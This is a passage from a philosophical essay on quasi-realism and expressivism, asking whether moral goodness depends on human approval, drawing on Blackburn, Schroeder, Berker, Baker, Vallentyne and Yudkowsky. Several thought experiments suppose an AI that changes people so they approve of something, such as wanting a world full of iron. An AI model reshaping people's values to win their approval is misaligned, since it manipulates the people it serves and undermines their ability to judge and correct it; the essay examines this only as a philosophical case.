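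Blackburn gave a general account of necessity in the paper "Morals and Modals". *Modal Quasi-Realism* (2006), a blog post, quotes the part about arithmetic. The philosopher Edward Craig had argued that we can't imagine in proper detail a world where arithmetic is different. Someone who tries to picture five apples and seven apples making thirteen will end up picturing a miscount, or an apple nobody noticed. Crispin Wright replied that this only shows something about us, and that concluding that arithmetic had to be as it is takes a further, doubtful step. Blackburn answers that people who insist that arithmetic is necessary are expressing their inability to imagine the alternative. They aren't inferring a fact about the universe from a fact about their minds, so they don't take the step Wright objects to.

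The blog post takes Blackburn to identify what is possible with what we could conceive under ideal conditions. If that is right, his view of necessity looks response-dependent, meaning that when we call something possible, we are saying how certain minds would respond to it. But Blackburn can draw the same distinction that expressivists draw in ethics. When we call arithmetic necessary, we express an inability rather than report one, just as we express disapproval rather than report it when we call cruelty wrong.

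The comparison with arithmetic has a limit. We can easily imagine people who approve of cruelty, and novelists and historians describe them in detail, but we find it hard to approve of the cruelty ourselves while we imagine it. So someone who says that cruelty would be wrong in any world is expressing a refusal to approve of it more than a failure of imagination. We can also expect others to argue with that refusal, whereas people don't argue about the sum of five and seven.

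### Goods that do depend on attitudes

Goodness can still depend on how people feel. Whether a party is good, for example, depends largely on whether the guests enjoy it. A quasi-realist can accept this, because her sensibility may respond to the guests' enjoyment just as it responds to a dog's pain. She rejects only particular claims of dependence, such as the claim that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it.

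The guests' enjoyment is also different from anyone's opinion that the party is good. Someone who wasn't there can judge that the party was good because the guests enjoyed themselves, but his judgment doesn't make it good, and he can be wrong if they were only being polite.

Blackburn imagines a community where it is insulting to give a present in return for a present, though among us this would usually be a friendly gesture. He accepts that the act would be wrong in that community, and that it would be right if the people there had different attitudes. The harm in breaking a convention about gifts comes from what the convention leads people to feel, unlike the harm in neglecting a child, which comes from the child's unmet needs.

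We can't tell which cases are like gifts and which are like neglect from the form of the sentences, which is the same in both. Expressivism doesn't settle the matter either. Someone might claim that neglect is like gift-giving, so that harsh parents are admirable in a society that admires them. Blackburn thinks this person has made a moral mistake, and he would argue with them about how children should be treated.

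It is sometimes unclear whether an act's wrongness depends on people's attitudes. A person who tells a cruel joke about a friend may say that nobody minded, and sometimes that is a good defence. Blackburn notes that even the principle about needless suffering becomes less certain when we consider people who like pain. We may decide that their liking it makes a difference, in which case our verdict will depend on their attitudes, but we will have reached that conclusion by asking what matters about pain.

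The quasi-realist has no general answer to whether Y would be good if an AI changed us to approve of it, because the answer depends on Y. If Y is a harmless pastime like stamp collecting, most of its value may lie in people's enjoyment of it, and she may judge that the changed people would have something good, though she might still object to how they came to want it. If Y is the suffering of dogs, she will say that our approval would not improve it. If Y is a world full of iron, she will ask what people would lose when iron replaced everything else. Someone who thinks the programmer's delight is enough to make the iron good is making a moral judgment, so she has to answer with moral reasons.

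## Is the mind-independence claim only a moral claim?

A quasi-realist can give moral reasons why a world full of iron would be bad however much we wanted it. Many critics think such reasons miss the point, because the critics are asking where the iron's badness could come from on her theory, if not from us, rather than whether the iron would be bad.

### Inside morality and outside it

Philosophers distinguish two readings of "kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone approved of it". On the internal reading, it is a moral claim about what should count for or against kicking dogs. On the external reading, it is a claim about what wrongness is or where it comes from. Blackburn and Gibbard offer only the internal reading. Sun lists critics who think quasi-realists can't avoid the external one, from Rasmussen in 1985 and Cassam in 1986 to A. W. Moore, Peacocke and Jenkins in the 2000s. On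 that reading, critics say, expressivists have to admit that wrongness depends on our attitudes.

The objection can take this form:

1. To think that kicking dogs is wrong is to disapprove of it.
2. A complete explanation of moral thought, given from outside morality, mentions people's attitudes and facts such as the dog's pain. It mentions no separate fact of wrongness.
3. A person with different attitudes could know all about the pain and not count it against the kicking.
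4. So, from outside morality, only our attitudes can explain why the pain makes the kicking wrong.
5. If our attitudes explain this, the wrongness depends on them.
6. When a quasi-realist answers that kicking dogs would be wrong whatever we felt, she is expressing another of these attitudes, which can't change what her theory implies.

The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Steps 1 to 3 concern why people judge that kicking dogs is wrong, and step 4 concerns why it is wrong. Sinclair draws this distinction when he says that expressivists have a theory of judgement and not of value. Köhler also argues, in *Expressivism and Mind-Dependence* (2014), that expressivism can't make morality depend on minds in an objectionable way, and tries to explain why philosophers keep thinking it does.

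The critic can reply that the two questions are easy to separate for grass, because grass has a colour and we also have beliefs about it. In the moral case, the expressivist explains the judgment and then stops. If asked what makes kicking dogs wrong, she will say that it hurts them. If the critic wants a different sort of answer, she will deny that there is one, which is what Blackburn meant by saying that talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing. I find no contradiction in this position, but a critic who thinks there must be a further answer has no reason yet to change his mind.

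A. W. Moore raises a related difficulty in *Quasi-realism and Relativism* (2002), a review of one of Blackburn's books. If a moral outlook reflects people's attitudes, then people with other attitudes would have another outlook, and theirs would seem to have an equal claim to truth. A quasi-realist can agree that they would have another outlook and would call it true. But on a minimalist view of truth, calling their outlook true means sharing it, and she doesn't share it. Moore allows that this relativism might amount to only the abstract possibility of an ethic that rivals ours.

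### The collapse into subjectivism

Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A problem for expressivism*, try to show that expressivists are subjectivists without knowing it. They begin with John Locke's point that words are voluntary signs and that nobody can agree to use a word for something they don't know. If someone asked you to use "Fred" for a certain shape but wouldn't let you see it, you couldn't enter into the agreement.

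They argue that the same goes for moral words. If English speakers use "wrong" to express disapproval, they must be able to recognise disapproval in themselves, and they use the word sincerely only when they believe they disapprove. But then it is hard to see why "that is wrong" should not be true when this belief is true and false when it is false. The sentence would report the speaker's disapproval as well as express it. "Kicking dogs would still be wrong if I didn't disapprove of it" would then mean something close to "I would still disapprove of kicking dogs if I didn't disapprove of it."

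Expressivists usually answer that "snow is white" expresses a belief without reporting that anyone has it. Jackson and Pettit accept this, but say that the speaker still reports the content of the belief, that snow is white. But if I approve of people giving to charity, the content of my approval is that people give to charity, and reporting that is not saying that giving is right. Jackson and Pettit also grant that "boo" and "hurrah" may have no truth conditions, but they attribute this to the loose and personal way in which such noises are tied to feelings, whereas we argue and reflect about which moral judgments to make.

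Schroeder (2010), in *Does Expressivism Have Subjectivist Consequences?*, responds by applying the argument to a non-moral sentence. People sincerely say "grass is green" only when they believe that grass is green. If the conditions for using a sentence sincerely were its truth conditions, "grass is green" would be true whenever the speaker believed it. That is absurd, so conditions of use can't be truth conditions. Schroeder thinks the whole point of expressivism is what he calls the parity thesis, that "stealing is wrong" is related to disapproval of stealing exactly as "grass is green" is related to the belief that grass is green. Any argument that expressivism implies subjectivism should therefore also imply that the colour of grass depends on our beliefs.

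I think this is a good answer to the argument from Locke, but it doesn't show that the parity thesis is true, and Jackson and Pettit's remark about content gives a reason to doubt that thesis. The belief that grass is green has a content that can be true or false, whereas disapproval of stealing is directed at stealing, which can't be true or false. Expressivists need their minimalism about truth and their logic of attitudes to overcome this difference. If those fail, expressivism is a bad account of what moral sentences mean, but it still won't follow that stealing is wrong because we disapprove of it.

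Other versions of the collapse argument claim less. Russ Shafer-Landau argued that an expressivist can't coherently deny "stealing is wrong just in case I disapprove of stealing". Schroeder agrees, but says that this is harmless. Nobody can coherently say "the earth is round, but I don't believe it" either, though it may well be true of somebody who says it. Suikkanen, in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, tries to generalize from such cases to the rule that anything is wrong if and only if I now disapprove of it. Schroeder compares this with the rule that anything is in Texas if and only if I now believe that it is. I can coherently reject the Texas rule, because I only need to think that I have missed something or made a mistake somewhere.

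Christopher Peacocke's more technical version, in *The Realm of Reason* (2004), uses two imagined worlds, one for the attitudes we judge with and one for the situation we judge. When Blackburn says that kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed it, he keeps our actual attitudes and changes only the situation. Peacocke takes both from the same world. If everyone there enjoys kicking dogs, then by their attitudes it isn't wrong. So in some worlds causing avoidable pain isn't wrong, judged by the attitudes held there, and Peacocke concludes that Blackburn has made wrongness depend on minds.

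Schroeder asks what "judged by that world's attitudes" means here. A subjectivist has to take it to mean that people in that world would speak truly if they said that kicking dogs was fine, which is a bad result. An expressivist can take it to mean only that they would think it was fine, which Schroeder calls an obvious but unfortunate truth. We could likewise judge the earth's shape by the beliefs of a world of people who think it is flat, and we would learn nothing about its actual shape.

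### What it takes and what it is

Jenkins (2005) accepts more of the quasi-realist's story than these critics do. Sinclair explains Jenkins's objection with Blackadder, a character in a British television comedy. What it takes for Blackadder to be funny may be that he sings a song about a goblin, but what it is for him to be funny is that he makes us laugh. Likewise, a quasi-realist can say that what it takes for kicking dogs to be wrong is that it hurts them, which has nothing to do with us. Jenkins worries that the quasi-realist must still say that what it is for kicking dogs to be wrong is that we respond to it in a certain way.

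Sinclair has two replies. The first is that quasi-realists only promised to make sense of what ordinary people say about morality, and it isn't obvious that ordinary people have any view about what it is, in this sense, for an act to be wrong. The second is that expressivists can answer the question without mentioning our responses in the way we do when explaining "funny". He suggests that for an act to be wrong is for a certain negative attitude towards it to be warranted by the standards of the practice through which people coordinate their attitudes and actions. He admits this is in many ways unsatisfactory.

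I think the first reply is safer. Once Sinclair says that wrongness is a matter of what the standards of a practice warrant, a critic will ask what would happen if the practice had different standards. If kicking dogs would then be fine, the view is again response-dependent, with standards in place of feelings. Sinclair could say that "warranted" is itself a moral word, which he uses with his own standards in mind, but that is another moral answer. The first reply avoids this problem because it offers no external account of wrongness. Its drawback is that the quasi-realist has no counterpart to something realists say, and how much that matters depends on how the two views differ.

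### Moral claims about objectivity

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that whether moral judgments can be true is itself a moral question, which philosophers can't settle from outside morality. This view seems to support Blackburn, but Dworkin also used it against expressivists, as Salinger (2023) explains in *Expressivism and moral independence*. He argued that expressivism fails if it can't make sense of everything people ordinarily say about morality, and that it is indistinguishable from realism if it can.

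The standard response is that expressivists and realists still disagree about what moral judgment is, and that this isn't a moral disagreement. Salinger defends this response by arguing that a moral claim helps to answer a question such as what to blame people for, while a theory of what blaming consists in is compatible with any answer.

Salinger adds that a claim can matter morally without being a moral claim. For example, it is a biological fact that dogs feel pain, and this matters a great deal to whether we may kick them. Similarly, someone could hold that if moral judgments only express attitudes, then no act is wrong unless people disapprove of it. Together with expressivism, this principle would make wrongness depend on us. But the principle is a moral one, and a quasi-realist can reject it for the same reasons she rejects conformism. Salinger concludes, as Blackburn did, that moral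 argument should settle whether morality depends on our attitudes.

The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer goes further, arguing in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism* (2017) that quasi-realism just is moral realism, defended on moral grounds. A woman who says that some older boys' mistreatment of a younger one *really* is wrong may mean that it is very bad, that little can be said for it, or that it is wrong whatever the boys or anyone else may think. Kramer takes all of these to be moral judgments. He is even willing to say that the principle against torturing babies for pleasure would have existed if there had never been any human beings, but he means only that such torture is wrong always and everywhere.

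Kramer thinks expressivism has a different job, explaining what people achieve by making moral statements. He compares it to the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a society with no rules for identifying, changing and enforcing its laws. The uncertainty and stagnation in such a society would show what these rules are for. But slave-owning societies had such rules too, and Hart's account doesn't settle which laws are just. Similarly, an account of what moral talk does for us leaves open which acts are wrong and why.

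If Kramer is right, the six-step objection fails, but a quasi-realist may not like the reason. Kramer thinks expressivism is misguided as an account of what moral sentences mean, and keeps it only as an account of what we use them for, so he rejects step 1 of the objection. Gibbard, who explains the content of a moral judgment by the norms or plans it rules out, could not accept this without giving up most of his theory.

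### Is it part of the concept of morality?

Nick Zangwill objected in 1994 that the mind-independence claim is too basic to be a moral opinion. As Sinclair sets out the argument, anyone who understands moral words knows that people can misapply them, since otherwise moral argument would be pointless. But nobody could misapply a word if applying it were enough to make it apply. So anyone who understands moral words must accept that thinking an act wrong doesn't make it wrong. Understanding moral words doesn't require holding any particular moral opinion, however. A man who decides that lying isn't wrong still has moral views, but if he decided that whatever he called wrong was wrong, we would doubt that he understood the word.

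Sinclair agrees that the mind-independence claim is built into moral thought, but he thinks it can still be a moral claim. If his argument about Freddy works, nobody can make moral judgments without rejecting Freddy's policy of treating his own moral judgments as automatically correct. Rejecting that policy still involves taking an attitude about how to form moral attitudes. Sinclair thinks that using moral concepts may require at least one moral commitment, just as understanding some descriptive words requires applying them to obvious cases.

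Zangwill expected this kind of reply. He objected that it makes horror at cruelty appropriate only because of further attitudes that regulate the horror, whereas we ordinarily think it is appropriate simply because of the cruelty. Sinclair answers that beliefs, too, are appropriate or inappropriate only within a practice of trying to get things right. And someone who has taken up the moral practice will explain her horror by pointing to the dog's pain, not to the practice.

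Sinclair acknowledges that the reply gives up Blackburn's reason for rejecting mind-dependence, which was that it is an unattractive moral view. If we can't make moral judgments at all without rejecting mind-dependence, its unattractiveness is no longer the reason to reject it.

Zangwill's argument shows only that a speaker can't treat her own moral judgments as correct just because she makes them. Like the argument about Freddy, it doesn't rule out the conformist, who can still be wrong about what his neighbours feel. The claim that matters for an AI aimed at our approval is that people's approval of something doesn't make it good, and Zangwill's argument leaves open whether that is an ordinary moral claim.

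### Sun's objection

Sun asks why, if the mind-independence claim is a moral claim, so few people seem to have noticed. Most philosophers who write about it take it to be about the nature of morality. They are also competent speakers who make moral judgments every day, and people don't usually mistake a view about how to behave for a description of how things are.

Sun argues that if quasi-realists misread the claim, realists can explain why. Expressivists have no room for moral facts in the realist's sense, so they need some other meaning for a sentence that seems to be about such facts. Quasi-realists can't give a similar explanation of why realists would misread the claim. On the quasi-realist view, the claim is a moral one and so is compatible with every theory of what moral judgments are. A realist could accept it as a moral claim and remain a realist, so her theory gives her no motive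 to misread it.

Sun supports this with a thought experiment in which a catastrophe changes the character of a whole community, so that its members come to hold different moral views about everything. We would still expect them to agree that thinking an act wrong doesn't make it wrong. If that were one of their moral views, it should have changed with the others.

Sinclair can say that a community with no commitment to mind-independence wouldn't have moral views at all, so the commitment has to survive. Sun therefore changes the story. Now the catastrophe alters how people would judge acts if they thought about them, but they haven't yet thought about any. They aren't using moral concepts, so Sinclair's condition for using them doesn't apply, and Sun thinks we would still expect them to accept mind-independence. But these people still have dispositions to make moral judgments. If Sinclair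 is right, a disposition to make *moral* judgments has to include this commitment, whatever else the catastrophe changed, so I don't think the second story adds much to the first.

The thought experiment also works less well for the approval of others. We can easily imagine a catastrophe that leaves people frightened, clannish and convinced that whatever the clan approves of is right. They would seem to have acquired a worse moral outlook, not a new theory about the nature of morality. By Sun's own test, then, "it would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" looks more like a moral claim than "it would be wrong even if I didn't think so" does.

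Sun's first argument, about philosophers, is harder to answer. Perhaps the best quasi-realist reply is that the same words can express both claims. A philosopher who has spent years asking what moral facts are will naturally hear "wrongness doesn't depend on us" as an answer to that question, even if her neighbour would say it to someone making excuses for cruelty. This reply explains the mistake without accusing anyone of stupidity, but it gives up the idea, which Blackburn sometimes suggests, that the words can have only the moral meaning.

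### What ordinary people think

Sun also says that ordinary people sometimes take the mind-independence claim to be about the nature of morality. The evidence is Jonas Olson's observation that people with no training in moral philosophy commonly object to expressivism because it makes morality depend on our minds. That is little evidence for a claim about speakers in general, and Sun otherwise relies on what we find intuitive.

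A quasi-realist can also understand the complaint as a moral objection that rests on a misunderstanding of the theory. A student who hears that moral judgments express attitudes may take this to mean that cruelty would be fine if enough people liked it, and object because she thinks it wouldn't be.

Researchers could test Sun's premise with a survey, but they would have to choose the questions carefully. Suppose they asked whether kicking dogs is wrong, and whether two people who disagreed about it could both be right. A quasi-realist and a realist would both say that it is wrong and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken, so the answers wouldn't show which reading of the mind-independence claim people have in mind.

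Suppose instead that the researchers asked people directly whether there are moral facts that don't depend on our judgments, and most said no. That would count against the explanation Sun thinks realists can give, that most of us implicitly believe in such facts. But it wouldn't help quasi-realists much either. They set out to show that expressivists are entitled to ordinary people's belief that morality is independent of our judgments, and that belief would be less common than they supposed.

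People's answers might also vary by issue. They might insist that one side must be mistaken about kicking dogs but not about eating meat. This pattern would fit the internal reading fairly well, since a person's moral views differ from issue to issue, while a theory about the nature of morality would presumably apply to all of them. But it might also reflect how confident people were or how much disagreement they expected.

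Some people think kicking dogs would still be wrong if everyone enjoyed it, and it would be more useful to ask them why. Someone who answers that it would still hurt the dogs is giving Blackburn's reason. Someone who answers that right and wrong aren't up to us may be giving Sun's reason, or may just be making the more general point that people's enjoyment is no excuse.

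## Does staying good under different approval show that goodness is independent of approval?

Kicking dogs would still be wrong if our feelings changed, because it would still hurt them. Most people who think that morality doesn't depend on us also want to deny that our feelings make kicking dogs wrong. Blackburn treats the two claims as one, because he takes "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean that it wouldn't be wrong if we didn't disapprove.

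### When two things always go together

Berker uses an example from the philosopher Michael DePaul to show that the two claims differ. Suppose utilitarians are right that we must always do whatever produces the most happiness, and suppose a lottery winner would produce the most happiness by giving her money away. Then if the gift didn't produce the most happiness, it wouldn't be her duty, and if it weren't her duty, it wouldn't produce the most happiness. Both conditionals are true, but the gift is her duty because it produces the most happiness, not the other way around.

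Blackburn could grant that the two claims differ in meaning, but say that if our disapproval made kicking dogs wrong, kicking them would stop being wrong once we stopped disapproving. Denying that it would stop being wrong would then be enough to deny that its wrongness depends on our disapproval. Berker answers that this still wouldn't tell us what "because" means, and that the inference fails in some cases. For example, a soldier may have a duty to advance because her major ordered it, even though she would still have had that duty if the major had kept quiet, since a sergeant would have given the same order.

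The same can happen with approval. Imagine a woman who thinks that kicking dogs is wrong for two reasons, either of which would be enough: it hurts the dog, and her neighbours hate it. She thinks it would be wrong even if her neighbours enjoyed it, since the dog would still suffer, but she also thinks that their disapproval helps to make it wrong. Sun holds that denying conditionals like "if her neighbours enjoyed it, kicking dogs wouldn't be wrong" captures an important part of what people mean by the independence of morality, but the woman's case shows that it doesn't capture all of it.

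### What a moral "because" might express

Berker thinks quasi-realists can explain "because" in another way. "Xanthippe is a widow because Socrates died" states what makes her a widow. "She dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar" states her grounds for an attitude. Berker proposes that when people state what makes an act right or wrong, they express an attitude that they hold on certain grounds. Someone who says that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them expresses her disapproval of kicking dogs, which is based on her belief that it hurts them.

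This explains why she can't then deny that kicking dogs is wrong, or that it hurts them, since she would lack the disapproval or the belief. It also accounts for partial explanations. Someone might say that he ought to return a book partly because it is Tuesday, and that the full reason is that it is Tuesday and he promised to return it then. His attitude towards returning the book is based on both beliefs. The proposal works for Gibbard too, since people also make plans for reasons.

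On this account, someone who says that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it expresses disapproval that she holds, like the conformist, because she believes that we disapprove. Blackburn can still call this a bad way to form a moral attitude, but he now objects to people's actual grounds for disapproving, rather than to what they would feel in an imagined world. He can therefore criticise the woman with two reasons, who passed his original test.

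Berker also considers a critic who accepts that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, but adds that the pain makes it wrong only because we love dogs. On his account, the addition would express disapproval that is based on a belief about pain only because of a further belief about our love of dogs. A quasi-realist whose disapproval isn't like this can reject the addition. The account is still incomplete, because the independence claim is the denial of a "because" claim, and Berker leaves it to quasi-realists to explain what people express by such denials.

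### The other half of Plato's question

Realists deny that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it, and say that we disapprove of it because it is wrong. Quasi-realists want to make both claims too. Berker thinks his proposal helps them with the first claim but makes the second difficult.

Suppose a woman says, "I disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong." She is giving her grounds for disapproving. If the grounds of an attitude are other states of mind, she means that she disapproves because she believes that kicking dogs is wrong. But for an expressivist like Blackburn, to believe that kicking dogs is wrong is to disapprove of it. She would then be saying that she disapproves of kicking dogs because she disapproves of it, which clearly isn't what she means.

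Berker considers several replies. An expressivist could say that attitudes rest on propositions and not on states of mind, but Berker argues that this either leads to the same result or leaves the expressivist unable to explain how one moral claim can be true because of another. Another suggestion is that the woman might be expressing a belief that she disapproves, which she holds because she does disapprove. Berker responds with the case of a man who disapproves of kicking dogs only to please his dog-loving wife, but is so sure of his own virtue that he sincerely says he disapproves because it is wrong. The suggestion can't account for his mistake, because it turns a sentence about why he disapproves into one about why he believes that he does.

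Gibbard and the philosopher Gideon Rosen suggested to Berker that people should never say they disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong. They should say instead that they disapprove of it because it causes pain. Berker replies that expressivists would still have to explain what the first sentence means, even if nobody ought to say it. His reply is fair, but the difficulty is a bigger problem for the quasi-realist's ambition to say everything a realist says than for the independence claim. A person can deny that her disapproval makes kicking dogs wrong without adding that its wrongness explains her disapproval.

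### Explaining by a more general rule

Baker (2021), in *If You're Quasi-Explaining, You're Quasi-Losing*, argues against the half of Berker's account that seemed to work. People often accept a general moral principle because it makes sense of particular judgments they already hold. Someone who condemns lying, theft and promise-breaking may conclude that they are all wrong because they treat people as mere means. Her disapproval of treating people as mere means then rests partly on her disapproval of lying. On Berker's account, she should therefore say that treating people as mere means is wrong because lying is wrong, but her view is that lying is wrong because it treats people as mere means.

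Baker starts instead from commands. "Louise, go to your room, because you told your brother to shut up!" makes sense, although a command doesn't state a fact. Baker thinks it implies a more general command, such as "go to your room whenever you tell a family member to shut up". Similarly, someone who says that lying is wrong because it treats people as mere means is giving a short argument: lying treats people as mere means, any act that does so is wrong, and so lying is wrong. Expressivists therefore need no special theory of "because", only an account of how moral arguments can be valid, which they already needed to answer Geach.

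Some valid arguments don't explain their conclusions, and Baker illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. If you type along a row, column or diagonal of a calculator's number pad and then back again, you get a six-digit number such as 123321 or 147741. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37. Dividing each of them by 37 would prove this but wouldn't explain it. A better proof shows that every one of them equals 1221 × (91*a* + 10*d*), where *a* is the first digit and *d* is the step between digits, and that 1221 is 37 × 33. Baker thinks that moral explanations should likewise identify something that many cases have in common, because this helps people agree about new cases and teach their judgments to others.

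On Baker's account, "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" relies on the principle that whatever we disapprove of is wrong. The conformist accepts this principle, but Blackburn rejects it on moral grounds, so his answer survives. Baker also finds "lying is wrong because my mother told me it's wrong" unsatisfying because it gives no guidance about acts she never mentioned. An appeal to our disapproval likewise gives no guidance about acts nobody has yet reacted to.

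Baker has more trouble explaining why moral explanations run one way, since on this account the direction depends on what we want to know. When we ask why lying is wrong, we want a general principle. When we ask why lying treats people as mere means, we want to know what such treatment consists in, and "because it is wrong" doesn't tell us. Baker allows that this could be a good answer in unusual circumstances, for example if God had told us that exactly the wrong acts treat people as mere means and given one of us a list of them. Anyone who thinks the direction of explanation has nothing to do with our interests will find this account too weak. Baker also holds that wrongness doesn't depend on anything in the way that Xanthippe's widowhood depends on Socrates' death. Wrongness then wouldn't depend on our approval, but it wouldn't depend on a dog's pain either, except in the sense that we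 can derive it from a principle about pain.

The eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley thought that the right acts are those that maximise happiness and also those that God commands, and that these are necessarily the same acts. He explained why we should obey God by appealing to our interest in a reward after death. Baker suggests that a theory with Paley's other claims but without this explanation may not settle whether God's command or the happiness makes an act right. A similar question arises about any theory on which goodness and approval necessarily go together.

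### Approval as it actually is

On some response-dependent theories, good things would stay good even if we approved of different things. David Lewis thought that values are what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He saw the objection that our psychology might have been different, so that we valued seasickness and petty sleaze above all else, and it seems wrong to say that they would then have been values. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, quotes a common reply from Lewis and David Wiggins, that values are the things we are *actually* disposed to value. When we imagine a world where people love sleaze, we still judge it by our own dispositions, so sleaze isn't valuable there. Philosophers call this rigidifying, because it holds our actual dispositions fixed while we imagine other things changing.

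Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, compares this with a theory about the word "water". We identify water as the clear stuff we drink and find in our rivers, and its chemical structure turns out to be H2O. If a different clear liquid flowed in the rivers of an imagined world, it wouldn't be water. In the same way, our disapproval might pick out a feature of acts, such as causing needless pain, and acts with that feature would be wrong in every world, whatever the people there felt about them.

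Vallentyne contrasts a rigidified view with one on which wrongness depends on how people in the agent's own society would react at the time. The second view implies that torture for fun is permissible among people who approve of it. The rigidified view avoids this result, and its defender can agree with Blackburn that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

Suppose a theorist says that valuable things are those we are actually disposed to value. If we ask her why sleaze isn't valuable, she will have to say that we aren't disposed to value it. People who love sleaze could adopt the same theory and say, just as truly, that honesty isn't valuable. Vallentyne notes that on some rigidified views moral words work like "here" and "now", which pick out different places and times depending on where and when they are used. Lewis doubted that rigidifying solved the problem, writing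 that it seems "more to hinder the expression of our worry than to make it go away".

Vallentyne thinks that defenders of rigidified views are really objectivists. He argues that if our disapproval only picks out a feature of acts, then wrongness is that feature, and disapproval helps explain what the word "wrong" means but doesn't make anything wrong. *Response-Dependent Realism* suggests that response-dependent theories more generally may be closer to robust realism than people suppose.

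Vallentyne assumes that two properties are identical if they necessarily go together. He acknowledges that there are other ways to individuate properties, and Berker's example shows why the choice matters here. If utilitarians are right, being our duty and producing the most happiness necessarily go together, yet one explains the other. So even if wrongness and causing needless pain necessarily go together, our disapproval might still explain why causing needless pain is wrong. The comparison with water doesn't remove this concern. It doesn't matter much that our drinking habits settled which liquid we call "water", but it would matter a great deal if only our approval settled what we ought to care about.

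Koons argues that holding our actual dispositions fixed doesn't give a single answer. Even under ideal conditions, a person committed to animal rights might condemn painlessly killing animals for food while someone else might not, because their earlier moral views shape their responses. To say whose responses should count, a theorist would need to know which of those moral views are correct, which is what the theory was supposed to determine.

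### Three sentences about approval

Many philosophers will reject "if we had approved of cruelty, it would have been good". They may still disagree with each other about "if we do in fact approve of cruelty, it is good" and "kindness is good because we approve of it".

| | If we had approved of cruelty, it would have been good | If we do in fact approve of cruelty, it is good | Kindness is good because we approve of it |
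|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rigidified view | No | Yes | Yes, though Vallentyne would say that approval only settles what "good" refers to |
| Quasi-realist | No | No | No |
| Realist | No | No | No |

The difference between "had approved" and "do in fact approve" is easier to see with water. If our rivers had contained another liquid, that liquid wouldn't have been water. But if chemists are mistaken and our rivers do in fact contain another liquid, then water is that liquid. Similarly, on the rigidified view, if we found out that people have always secretly approved of some form of cruelty, we would have found out that this cruelty is good.

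A quasi-realist can say that if we discovered that people approve of cruelty, we would only have learned something unpleasant about them. On Blackburn's later account of conditionals, to accept "if we do in fact approve of cruelty, it is good" is to commit oneself to favouring cruelty on learning that people approve of it. The quasi-realist refuses this commitment for the same reason she refuses to be a conformist. Refusing is harder when the approval is her own, because if she discovers that she approves of cruelty, she is presumably already inclined to call it good.

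Realists deny that our approval would make cruelty good, but some might treat approval as evidence of goodness. Koons distinguishes responses that indicate that an act is right from responses that make it right. A realist who trusts people's judgment could therefore say that if everyone approves of something after careful thought, it is probably good.

### Is Yudkowsky's fixed question a rigidified view?

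Yudkowsky's claim that "right" names a fixed question looks like a rigidified view. Human minds determine which question "right" names, just as our rivers determine which liquid "water" names, and the question stays the same when we imagine people who want something else. Yudkowsky says that after the AI has changed the programmer, something other than "should" directs him. This is like a chemist saying that the liquid in some imagined river isn't water.

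Yudkowsky's readers objected to this part of his view, saying that morality would still be up to us. If the question comes from human psychology, then people with a different psychology would have asked a different question, and they could have answered it correctly. Ord's example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure, raises another difficulty. Yudkowsky says that her question already includes her openness to arguments that would change her values, so it is hard to say what her question is without saying what she would come to accept. This makes his view look more like the one Ord attributed to him.

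But Yudkowsky rejected Ord's summary, and his example of the two calculators helps to defend him. A calculator's circuits determine that it adds, but they don't make 2 + 3 equal 5. Likewise, our psychology might determine which moral question we ask without making any answer correct. On this reading, Yudkowsky is what Vallentyne would call an objectivist. But his critics can use the same example. A calculator built to multiply would display 6 when we pressed 2 and 3, and 6 would be the correct answer to its question. We can't use arithmetic to decide which calculator to build.

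Yudkowsky would reject both "if we had approved of cruelty, it would have been good" and "kindness is good because we approve of it", since he says that wanting something doesn't make it right. He can even reject "if we do in fact approve of cruelty, it is good", because people can get the answer to their question wrong, as a faulty calculator does. But if the correct and full answer to the question in our minds does in fact favour cruelty, he seems to have to say that cruelty is right, because "right" just names that question. So his view is best understood as rigidified, holding fixed the whole standard people judge by and not what they happen to approve of.

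It therefore matters when the standard is fixed. Suppose an AI changes people so that they want iron. If "right" refers to the standard people have when they use the word, they will speak truly when they say it is right to make more iron, and we speak truly when we deny it. Vallentyne mentions tying moral words to some privileged earlier use instead. The changed people would then be mistaken, but someone would have to decide which use to privilege. An engineer who fixes the standard as whatever the programmer wants when the AI is switched on faces the same problem, because something may already have distorted those wants. A quasi-realist doesn't need to choose a moment, since she can ask directly what people would lose if iron replaced everything else. But she has to answer with her current attitudes, which may also have been distorted.

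## Can quasi-realists think that their own deepest approvals are mistaken?

A quasi-realist whose attitudes may already be distorted needs to be able to doubt them, as most people sometimes do. Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* gives the example of Ava, a student whose term paper argues that eating meat is wrong. She is confident of her thesis, but she knows that many intelligent people disagree with her, and she admits that she might be mistaken.

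Suppose Ava also accepts quasi-realism. If she says she might be mistaken about the colour of grass, she means that her belief may not match the grass. On her theory, though, her opinion about meat is an attitude, and attitudes aren't meant to match anything. In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) compares them with desires. A man who believes the cat is on the mat when it isn't is mistaken, but if he only wants the cat to be there, he is just unsatisfied.

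Minimalism about truth lets Ava say that her opinion is mistaken if eating meat isn't wrong. Nobody can say much more than that about what makes an opinion about grass mistaken. But minimalism doesn't explain what she is doing when she doubts herself. She can't be expressing the opinion that eating meat isn't wrong, because she thinks it is.

### Blackburn's account of self-doubt

In *Ruling Passions*, Blackburn lists some qualities he admires in people who make moral judgments: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He notices that people who lack these qualities form bad opinions, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to suppose he was an exception. So he can think that some of his own opinions may come from a lack of information or imagination, and that he might give them up if he were better informed or more imaginative.

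An expressivist can accept every part of this. Admiring sensitivity is an attitude, and thinking that one would change one's mind after becoming more sensitive is a belief about one's own psychology. Ava, for example, can wonder whether she would still condemn all meat-eating if she knew more about herders who have little else to eat, without having to compare her opinion with a moral fact.

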